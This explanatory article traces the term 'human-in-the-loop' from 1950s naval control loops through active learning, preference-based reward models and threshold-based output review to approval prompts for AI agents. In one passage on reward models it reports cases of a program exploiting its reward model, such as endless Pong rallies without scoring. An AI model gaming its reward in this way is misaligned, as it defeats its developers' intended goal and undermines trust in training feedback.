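# How human-in-the-loop changed from labelling training data to approving AI agents' actions

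## Where the phrase comes from and what it has meant

Human-in-the-loop describes an arrangement in which an automated system needs a person's input at some step. Engineers began using the term in the middle of the twentieth century for people who aimed guns and steered aircraft. Writers on simulation, machine learning and European AI policy later gave it other meanings. In machine learning, the person has usually labelled examples, ranked a program's answers or checked its results. Since AI systems began to operate other software on a user's behalf, the phrase also covers a person who must approve an action before the system takes it, such as sending an email, running a command or deleting a file.

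### The original loop

A thermostat is a simple example of a control loop. A sensor measures the temperature of a room, and the thermostat compares the reading with the setting and switches on the heater if the room is too cold. Engineers call this a loop because the heater's effect on the room shows up in the next measurement. If a person with a thermometer and a switch replaces the thermostat, the loop still works, but only because that person checks the temperature and switches the heater.

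The loops that concerned the US Navy in the 1950s ran faster. A gunner tracking an aircraft moves a handle to close the gap between the sight and the target, sees the new gap and moves the handle again. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954), of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, treated this kind of operator as one part of the machinery. They cited evidence that people respond more precisely and less variably when the task is simpler, at least over short periods. They concluded that designers should arrange the mechanical parts so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier", which makes a signal proportionally larger and does nothing else.

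They gave designers two ways to do this. "Unburdening" relieves the operator of acting as an integrator, a part that accumulates a quantity over time. A gunner following a target moving at constant speed has to keep turning the handle even when the sight is aligned, unless a mechanism keeps the gun turning at that rate. "Quickening" lets operators know immediately what their own movements have done, which matters when a heavy machine responds late.

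The wish for simplicity came from the mathematics. In *Human Where?*, a history of the phrase and related terms, Anderson and Fort (2022) quote Birmingham and Taylor on the problem with human adaptability. People compensate for a badly designed system, which is convenient for the designer, but they behave differently in the next system, so an equation that describes the operator in one loop is wrong for another. Birmingham and Taylor preferred to replace people with mechanical parts wherever feasible, except where safety required someone to watch the machine anyway. That person could also do some of the work if they did it better than a mechanism.

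They treated watching for safety as a separate job from being in the loop. The first human in the loop had to close a gap between two points on a display, a task meant to require as little judgement as possible. People are now asked to approve an AI system's actions for nearly the opposite reason, to apply judgement, and that role descends from the job of watching for safety.

The earliest printed use of "human in the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is in a 1958 progress report from the same naval laboratory, in notes by Birmingham and colleagues on target tracking. They searched the Internet Archive and Google Scholar by hand, so an older instance may exist. They suspect that engineers were already saying it in the 1940s. A 1948 text uses "components in the loop", and in 1963 Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among catchphrases already in use.

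### Other people in other loops

The phrase then took on other meanings. Anderson and Fort found a 1979 paper in which the human in the loop chooses parameters for a program that turns graphs and tables into equations, because the computer could not yet do that part efficiently. In a 1985 paper, the human is a hidden operator who stands in for part of an automated system while its designers work out the interface. By 1988 the phrase could describe a simulation in which people act in real time, a sense still common for flight simulators. A 1993 machine learning paper used it for a person who trains an algorithm, whereas by 1995 military writers were using it for simulations that train the person taking part. Other writers at the time meant only that a person was involved in some way.

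Related terms have also been used inconsistently. The earliest use of "human on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found, from 2000, concerns touch devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, not supervision. In 2011 the term described a person monitoring software that plans drone missions, and a year later it described a person actively guiding such software. "Out of the loop" has meant both removing people from a control system entirely and leaving them able to retake control, as when a ship's navigator has to take over from full automation after losing track of the situation.

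Usage has since settled enough to be workable, partly through the debate over autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a person must start the action. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody starts the action or supervises it. The first two differ when the person doesn't respond, because an in-the-loop system waits and an on-the-loop system carries on.

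European policy divided the categories differently. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory group set up by the European Commission, published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. As Anderson and Fort report the definitions, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A human on the loop can intervene during its design and monitor it in operation. A human in command can oversee its activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made clear the same day. The Commission added that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the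 more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

Anderson and Fort object that the expert group's 2019 definition drops several established meanings of human-in-the-loop, including the training of an algorithm. The definition does exclude someone paid to label emails for a spam filter, because that person has no power over any decision the finished filter makes. The definition is also loose, because it requires only that a person be able to intervene. A supervisor with a stop button therefore qualifies even if the system never waits for an answer. Anderson and Fort would drop human-in-the-loop and its related terms and instead rate how far people take part in the communities that produce a technology. But for comparing labelling with approval, it is enough to reserve human-in-the-loop for systems that need a person's input and to state each time which step needs it.

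### An approval prompt from 1978

The newest use of the phrase in AI has an old description. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, in a 188-page report from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fully autonomous robots for such work did not exist, and the authors doubted that anyone yet knew how to build them. They therefore laid out the options between a person doing everything (level 1) and a computer that decides and acts while ignoring the person (level 10). At levels 2 and 3 the computer offers a set of choices or narrows them to a few. At levels 8 and 9 it acts first and reports only if someone asks, or only if it decides to. The levels in between divide up the authority to act:

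| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing |
| 5 | Suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The action has already happened |

Inagaki (2003) gives a good example of level 4 in *Adaptive Automation*. When an aircraft's collision-avoidance system predicts a mid-air collision, it tells the pilots what to do ("climb, climb, climb"), and they are supposed to begin within five seconds. They may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. The system cannot move the aircraft itself, so the advice has no effect until a pilot acts on it. If the same system were connected to the controls and had a button marked "approve", it would be at level 5.

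At level 5, the computer proposes one action and carries it out if the person approves, and many AI agents now handle some of their actions this way. A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and *training* is the process of adjusting those numbers, usually by working through many examples. When a model only writes text, people have to act on it themselves. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. A *tool call* is one operation the agent asks software to carry out, such as sending an email or deleting a file. With many agents, the software holds certain tool calls and shows the user an *approval prompt*, a message asking the user to allow or deny the call.

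The resemblance also holds for the original 1978 table, which ran to three pages before later authors condensed it into the familiar ten lines. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) went back to that table. The original separates the human's functions from the computer's and joins them with arrows. It lists "approve action" as a separate function from selecting an action and from starting one. The condensed version also lost some detail. In the level 6 row that Johnson and colleagues adapt from the original, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it"; in the short list, the human has a restricted time for a veto.

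Engineers kept refining the idea long before anyone applied it to AI agents. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), written for the US Air Force, describes automation as a subordinate and sorts the kinds of authority a supervisor can give it. Under "approval", the subordinate submits a plan and waits for the supervisor to accept it. Under "override", the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor steps in. Ordinary office software also has level 5 features. For example, *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) describes a program that sorts documents into topic groups, suggests merging or splitting groups, and makes the change when the user clicks "accept".

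The scale fits agents less well in that an agent's task may take dozens of steps. Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole activities. A user who approves each outgoing email is at level 5 for the sending, but may have had no say in which messages the agent read or what it looked up. Inagaki describes a refinement that helps by giving separate levels to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Miller also adds how broad the task is and how many resources the subordinate may use. An assistant told "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more freedom than one told which website to book through, even if both must ask before paying.

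Critics have also objected to using a single scale. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" and puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a designer can aim for a lot of both. Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels are ordered from less machine power to more. They question whether autonomy is really low when a computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were. The same question applies to level 5, where the person sees one proposal and none of the alternatives. These are good reasons not to read the numbers as a measure of safety, but the comparison with approval prompts relies only on the description of level 5, which these criticisms do not undermine.

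### Before release, after the output, before the action

For AI systems, what a person can achieve depends heavily on when they act. Suppose a company builds an email assistant, and a customer writes asking to move Thursday's meeting to Friday.

Before the company releases the assistant, it pays people to judge the model's writing. One of them sees the customer's message and two replies, and picks the reply that answers the question more clearly. This choice is an *annotation*, meaning a person's answer about an example, recorded to train or test the model. Nobody sends either reply, and the meeting may be invented. If the company trains the model on this choice and many others, the choice can slightly change how the assistant writes to everybody. In some projects the model also picks which examples people label next, a method called active learning.

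After release, a sales manager opens the real message and finds a draft reply offering three o'clock on Friday. The manager will be on a train then, and changes the time before sending the reply. This is *output review*, a check of a finished result before anyone relies on it. The correction fixes that one email but doesn't change the model. If the manager closes the window instead, the draft stays unsent and does no harm.

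The company then turns the assistant into an agent with access to the manager's calendar and mail account. When told to sort out the Thursday meeting, the agent reads the message, looks for a free hour, writes a reply and issues a tool call to send it. The software holds the call and shows the manager the recipient and the text for *approval*. If the manager presses "allow", the email goes out with the wrong time in it, and the agent continues with its next planned step. If the manager presses "deny", the email is not sent, though the agent may propose another. The agent's configuration determines whether it also had to ask before moving the calendar entry.

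All three people can claim to be in a loop, but the loops differ. The annotator's choices feed back into the model's parameters, usually long before customers use the model. The manager who edits a draft completes a loop in the engineer's sense only if the correction goes back to the assistant. The manager at the approval prompt is part of a running process that has paused for an answer. That role is the closest to the gunner's, although the manager has to judge whether an action is a good idea rather than just follow a target.

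These meanings sometimes overlap. Clicking "send" under a draft combines review and approval, because the same click accepts the text and releases it. If the company stores the manager's denials and trains the next model on them, each "deny" stops an email and is also an annotation.

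## Labelling and ranking examples to train a model

An annotator either labels an example by putting it in a category or ranks several outputs from best to worst. Training software stores this answer with the example, compares it with the model's current prediction, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the next prediction for that example is slightly closer to the answer. It does this across the whole dataset, often several times.

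### Choosing what to label

Suppose the company behind the email assistant wants to recognise messages that ask to move a meeting. It needs a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, in this case by giving each message a probability of being such a request. The company has 100,000 old messages and can afford to label 1,000. If it drew them at random, most would have nothing to do with meetings. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, point out that a random sample can miss a rare category entirely. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no examples of it.

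Active learning instead bases the choice on the classifier's own predictions:

1. People label a few messages, and the software trains a first classifier on them.
2. The classifier gives every message in the unlabelled pool a probability.
3. The software sends the messages with the least certain predictions to a person, who labels them.
4. The software retrains the classifier on all the labels collected so far and returns to step 2.
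5. The project stops when the money runs out, or when the classifier does well enough on a separate set of labelled messages.

The usual rule for step 3 is uncertainty sampling. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives a version that works for any number of categories:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x P(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x)$$

For each message *x*, ŷ is the label to which the classifier gives the highest probability. The software picks the message whose best label has the lowest probability. Here it is for three messages:

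| Message | Probability that it asks to move a meeting | Most likely label | Probability of that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could we do Friday instead?" | 0.97 | Yes | 0.97 |
| "Thursday is looking difficult" | 0.55 | Yes | 0.55 |
| "Thanks for Thursday's slides" | 0.20 | No | 0.80 |

The second message has the lowest figure in the last column, so it goes to a person. With two categories, this means choosing the message whose probability is nearest to 0.5. With three or more, other measures of uncertainty can rank the messages differently. Entropy, for example, uses all the probabilities. If one message has probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 and another has 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, the formula above picks the first, but entropy picks the second because its probability is spread more widely.

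Settles illustrates the benefit with 400 made-up points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 random points gets 70% of the rest right, and one trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty sampling gets 90%. Most of the random points lie deep inside one cluster or the other, so they don't help much in locating the border. The gain was smaller on real text. In telling messages about baseball from messages about hockey, a classifier reached 81% accuracy with 30 chosen labels and 73% with 30 random ones.

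Lewis and Gale, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had reported much larger savings. They took 371,454 headlines from the Associated Press newswire and trained classifiers to recognise ten rare subjects, such as Burma, bonds and hostages. Each run began with three headlines on the subject. The software then chose four more in each of 249 rounds, for 999 labels in total. In most cases the resulting classifier matched one trained on 100,000 or more random headlines. For six of the ten subjects it beat a classifier trained on all 319,463 headlines set aside for training. More data should not make a classifier worse, so Lewis and Gale suspected that their training method handled large datasets badly. The comparison therefore probably overstates the benefit of uncertainty sampling. The software looked up labels derived from the news agency's keywords instead of asking annotators, so the experiment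 measured how many labels a classifier needs but not how well people supply them.

The method has known weaknesses. Poor starting examples can delay it, as when Lewis and Gale's three initial headlines were untypical of their subject. It also tends to pick unusual items. A garbled message may have a probability of exactly 0.5 but resemble nothing else in the pool, so its label hardly improves the other predictions. Settles describes a correction that multiplies each item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. He also recounts a 1992 experiment in which the software generated its own images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of them contained no recognisable character, which is a good reason to choose from real examples instead. Researchers have since proposed many rules that are more elaborate, but *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms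 the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) still found the original method hard to beat on tabular data.

### Several annotators for each item

Annotators make mistakes, and uncertainty sampling probably sends them a disproportionate number of confusing items. A common precaution is to have several people label the same item. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied when this improves the data, after online marketplaces had made non-expert labels cheap.

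The project's managers first need to know how far the annotators agree, and the raw percentage can mislead them. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 messages as requests to move a meeting, and they give the same answer on 90. Two people who marked ten messages each at random would already agree on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement above chance by the largest amount possible:

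$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With a kappa of 0.44, these two annotators probably understand the task differently. A high kappa would be reassuring but would not prove them right, since both could be making the same mistake.

The simplest way to pool the answers is a majority vote. Take five annotators who are each right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on a message makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

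$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

A majority vote among five mediocre annotators produces labels that are right about 94% of the time. Accuracy approaches 100% as more annotators are added, a result that dates to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on juries. This holds only if each annotator is right more than half the time. If they are usually wrong, adding more makes the labels less accurate.

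The benefit of a majority vote also depends heavily on whether annotators make independent errors. If all five make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, and paying the other four adds no accuracy. In an intermediate case, one message in ten is so misleading that every annotator gets it wrong. To be right 80% of the time overall, each annotator must be right on 89% of the other messages. If their errors on those are independent, the majority of five is right on 98.8% of them, or 89% of all messages. Adding more annotators could not raise that above 90%, because they would all get the misleading messages wrong.

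Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. In the form that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives, *N* voters whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. The correlation in the example is about 0.44, so the five annotators are worth 1.8. Even a thousand of them would be worth less than 2.3.

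### From rankings to a reward model

Categories don't help much with a question such as which of two replies to a customer is better. Annotators could score each reply out of ten, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The research, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used reinforcement learning on simulated robots and Atari games. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviour and training shifts it towards whatever earns a higher reward. A programmer normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is difficult for something like a good backflip.

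Contractors instead watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or say they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers used the answers to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any clip, and then trained the robot's controller to earn high scores. People judged less than 1% of what the controller did, and the reward model scored the rest.

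The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If the reward model gives one reply to the customer a score of 2 and another a score of 1, the formula predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the odds of a win.

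To fit the model, the software computes a penalty for each comparison, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picks the first reply, the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator picks the second, the penalty is 1.31, and the software makes a larger adjustment that brings the scores closer together. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where the total penalty is smallest. If people choose one kind of reply over another three times out of four, the gap between the scores should end up near 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3.

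Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. The model therefore never puts the chance of the less likely choice below 5%, which keeps the penalty for a mistaken click below 3. Without this assumption, a mistaken click against a clip scored 10 points higher would bring a penalty of 10, and the software might distort many other scores to reduce it.

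They also borrowed from active learning by training three reward models on different samples of the answers and showing people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random.

With 700 human answers per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the simulated robotics tasks, although the program had no access to the official reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

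A program can also learn to exploit errors in its reward model. In one test with simulated comparisons, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. The program sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring, which led to endless rallies. The early clips contained nothing like this, so the reward model had no examples from which to learn to give it a low score. Collecting new comparisons during training largely prevented the problem.

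OpenAI later applied the method to following written instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained a model in three stages. First, the contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, a large language model, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of a larger set of prompts. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was a quick way to collect data for a reward model. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores on about 31,000 prompts that had no human-written answers. They penalized the language model for moving too far from the first-stage model, which limited how much it could exploit the reward model's errors.

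The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time when both models were the largest size. They also preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Pairs of contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose answers had trained them, and 70% of those made by other contractors. A model can evidently learn a good deal from people who disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons, provided they lean the same way on average. But agreement among 40 contractors shows only what those contractors like, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not with human values in general.

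### Labels from other models

Since about 2022, developers have increasingly used language models instead of people to label data, especially where the categories are simple. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes how early studies often found language models better than individual online workers, and later ones still found them strong compared with whole teams that used quality checks. In the paper's own study, experts answered questions only about the hard cases, identified by disagreement between models. With that small amount of help, the models revised the written labelling instructions, and the result worked better than a version the experts had developed by hand.

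The labour saved varies a lot with the task. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that AI labelling reduced human labour by 27%, 52% and 85% for three types of problem in a system for moderating short videos. A label from a model run on the company's own machines cost about 7% as much as a human one. The best version used a form of uncertainty sampling in which a simpler model labelled everything first and the doubtful cases went to a more capable model instead of a person.

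Cheap labels are useful only if a model trained on them works. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a 2025 project in which several language models voted on whether texts showed media bias, producing 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained only on those labels performed about as well as classifiers trained on smaller sets of expert labels. They also outperformed the language models that produced the labels, perhaps because training averaged out some of the scattered errors. These results may not hold for other tasks. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier research in which small changes to a prompt changed the labels, and in which models did worse on hate speech and sarcasm, where the right label depends on context.

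Researchers therefore often test an AI annotator against people before using it widely. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), two of the authors examined ideas from 150 papers and compared their judgements with GPT-5.4-mini's. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.93 on three kinds of judgement, and the model then labelled everything else.

Language models now do much of the ranking too, at least when researchers evaluate other models. Replacing five human annotators with a panel of models from different companies may give fewer independent judgments than the panel's size suggests, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, however the researchers weighted their votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that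 when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Using better models as judges may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among the more accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer. The Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models treats a comparison the same way whether a person or an AI made it. If AI judges share a bias towards long answers, collecting more comparisons from them will only give a more precise estimate of that bias. These studies measure AI judges in evaluation, not in training, so it is hard to tell how many of the rankings used to train current models still come from people.

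People remain involved mostly as a check. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) still calls human evaluation the gold standard for annotating text, and considers AI evaluators most reliable when they work alongside human annotators. *DALL* (2026) says people increasingly confirm or correct a model's labels instead of writing their own, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. If five people all see the same suggested label before answering, their answers are no longer independent, so the 94% calculated above would not apply.

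### How annotation projects handle delay and error

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on how practitioners work. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Of the 138 who had ever run short of annotated data, 94% said the shortage was still a limiting factor when training models on labelled examples. Only 30% thought that AI-generated training data could, or soon would, solve the kinds of task they worked on. The sample leans towards European academics, and some respondents were recruited through emails to hundreds of people who had written active-learning papers, but leaving those respondents out barely changes either figure. Attitudes to AI-generated data may well have shifted since, given the results from 2026.

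The survey covered 33 active-learning projects with human annotators that had started since 2020. Uncertainty sampling was the most common selection rule, used in 13 projects, followed by disagreement between models, used in five. Thirteen projects stopped when the time or money ran out, and only four used an algorithm to decide when to stop. Respondents rated 30 of the projects successful, though only 22 said active learning had been as effective as they intended.

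Annotators in these projects often had to wait while the model retrained between rounds, which took anywhere from less than a minute to a week. Of the 63 respondents who had used active learning, 24 would accept a wait of a day or more. Waiting times were a notable complaint in a similar survey in 2009. Nothing goes wrong during the wait, because nobody is relying on the unfinished model. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the robot's controller continued training while people's comparisons came in. When one contractor strayed from the usual schedule, the robot in that run made irregular progress.

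The lack of a deadline also leaves time to correct mistakes. Of the 48 projects with human annotators in the survey, including older ones, 21 had to change their categories partway through because of difficult examples. In 12 of those, people relabelled the earlier items. In 15 of the 48, no item had more than one annotation, so labels could not be decided by majority vote.

A model can learn from a dataset with a fair number of errors because each label is one among many. Lewis and Gale's "bonds" category was meant for financial bonds, but the keywords also matched an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond. Trained on 999 labels, the classifier still learned to find most of the right headlines. Ouyang and colleagues' project used rankings for about 33,000 prompts, so one careless ranking had little influence. Active learning reduces this protection, since a wrong label has more influence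 among 1,000 labels than among 300,000.

Errors that all labellers share do not average out, and they often come from the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, even if the user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. The first instruction affected all of the training data, whereas one contractor misreading it would have affected only a small part.

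## Checking a model's outputs before they are used

When a model is in use, each mistake can affect a particular customer, patient or payment. In output review, a person confirms, corrects or discards the model's answer. Few organisations can check every answer from a busy system, so they have to choose which ones a person sees.

### How a review queue works

Suppose the company with the email assistant also uses a model to read the amount due from scanned supplier invoices. A simple review queue has five steps:

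1. The model reads an invoice and returns an amount, 1,840 dollars, with a confidence score of 0.93. The score is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right.
2. The software compares the score with a threshold, here 0.98.
3. Answers at or above the threshold go straight to the payment system. This one is below it, so the software puts it in a queue for a person.
4. A clerk opens the scan next to the model's answer, sees that the supplier is asking for 1,340 dollars, and corrects the amount.
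5. The software sends the corrected amount to the payment system and stores it with the scan. Developers can later use it to retrain the model or adjust the threshold.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a system like this for content moderation. A language model classifies each item, and a second model estimates the probability that the classification is right, using signals such as the language model's reported confidence. Moderators see the items where that probability is too low.

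Uncertainty sampling also sends people the doubtful cases, but it does so because their labels help the model learn about other examples. The clerk's correction is useful mainly because it stops a wrong payment, so an invoice for a very large sum may deserve a check even if the model has learned from thousands like it.

The stored corrections all come from answers below the threshold, so the company learns nothing about the model's confident mistakes unless people also check a random sample of the accepted answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives a medical example of how errors can go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors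 had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could learn little about the overall error rate.

### When a check is worth its cost

The threshold of 0.98 comes from comparing two costs. Let *q* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. Accepting the answer without a check costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, checking costs *c*. A check is therefore cheaper when

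$$(1-q)L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs one dollar and an error costs 50, the threshold is 1 − 1/50, or 98%:

| Probability that the answer is right | Average cost of accepting it (dollars) | Cost of a review (dollars) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.00 | 1.00 | Review |
| 0.93 | 3.50 | 1.00 | Review |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Equal |
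| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Accept |

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that the same threshold is the only one that minimises expected loss when a language model must either act on its prediction or hand the decision to a person.

The cost of a review is fairly easy to estimate from the clerk's time and wages. At 30 dollars an hour, a two-minute review costs one dollar. The cost of an error varies much more. If a wrong supplier phone number costs the company only two dollars, the threshold for phone numbers is 50%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also argues that no single threshold is generally best for fields with different costs.

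It also gives a version of the rule for reviewers who make mistakes. If a reviewed answer has a probability *r* of still being wrong, a check is worthwhile when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. With a 1% chance of a remaining error, the threshold for the invoices falls to 97%. This assumes that reviewed answers are equally likely to be wrong however doubtful they were before review. If reviewers instead catch a fixed fraction *d* of the model's errors and never change a right answer to a wrong one, the threshold is 1 − *c*/(*dL*). For a clerk who catches half of the errors, it is 96%. When reviewers make mistakes, the company has less reason to pay for reviews but also loses more money to errors, so a lower threshold does not mean the system is safer.

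All of these formulas need *q* to be the real probability. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 98% of the answers scored at 0.98 are right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns against using Chow's rule with scores estimated from data, as nearly all scores are in practice. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), answers with a score of at least 0.9 were right only 81.5% of the time on the median of 18 tasks. If each error cost 50 dollars, accepting those answers would cost an average of 9.25 dollars per answer. The scores still helped to rank answers on most of the tasks, so a company can use poorly calibrated scores if it sets the threshold by checking how accurate the answers are at each score level.

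The probability also has to refer to the right unit. If an invoice has ten fields, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole invoice has only about a 90% chance of being right.

### Choosing how many radiologists read a scan

Breast cancer screening is the best-measured case. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a breast X-ray, because the second may notice a cancer that the first missed. Most women screened don't have cancer, so most second readings find nothing. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial used an AI system to decide which mammograms needed a second reading.

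In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software to randomly assign each woman to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they first read the images without the AI's marks. For scores of 8 and above, they then turned on marks showing suspicious areas. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, although the researchers instructed them to recall anyone in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

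The scores separated the examinations very effectively among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading for each cancer found in the lowest group, four hours in the middle group and half an hour in the highest. By the routing rule, radiologists should read the lowest group's examinations if finding a cancer is worth more than about 100 hours of their time. The trial didn't test leaving those examinations to the AI. Keeping the final decision with radiologists was also a practical way to meet medical and legal requirements.

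*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI cut the reading workload by 44% over the whole trial, with 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the group without AI. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

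Screening can detect more cancers and still miss just as many, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a clear result. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the result ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set for judging AI-supported screening no worse.

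This is strong evidence for the whole procedure but not for any one part of it, because the AI group differed from the standard group in the number of readers, the visible risk scores and the marks on the images. No group used AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI's judgement. It also used one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre, and Sánchez notes that none of its three reports measured deaths from breast cancer.

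A threshold that works in one clinic may also need adjusting in another. When researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, they had to recalibrate its threshold because of a shift in the data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

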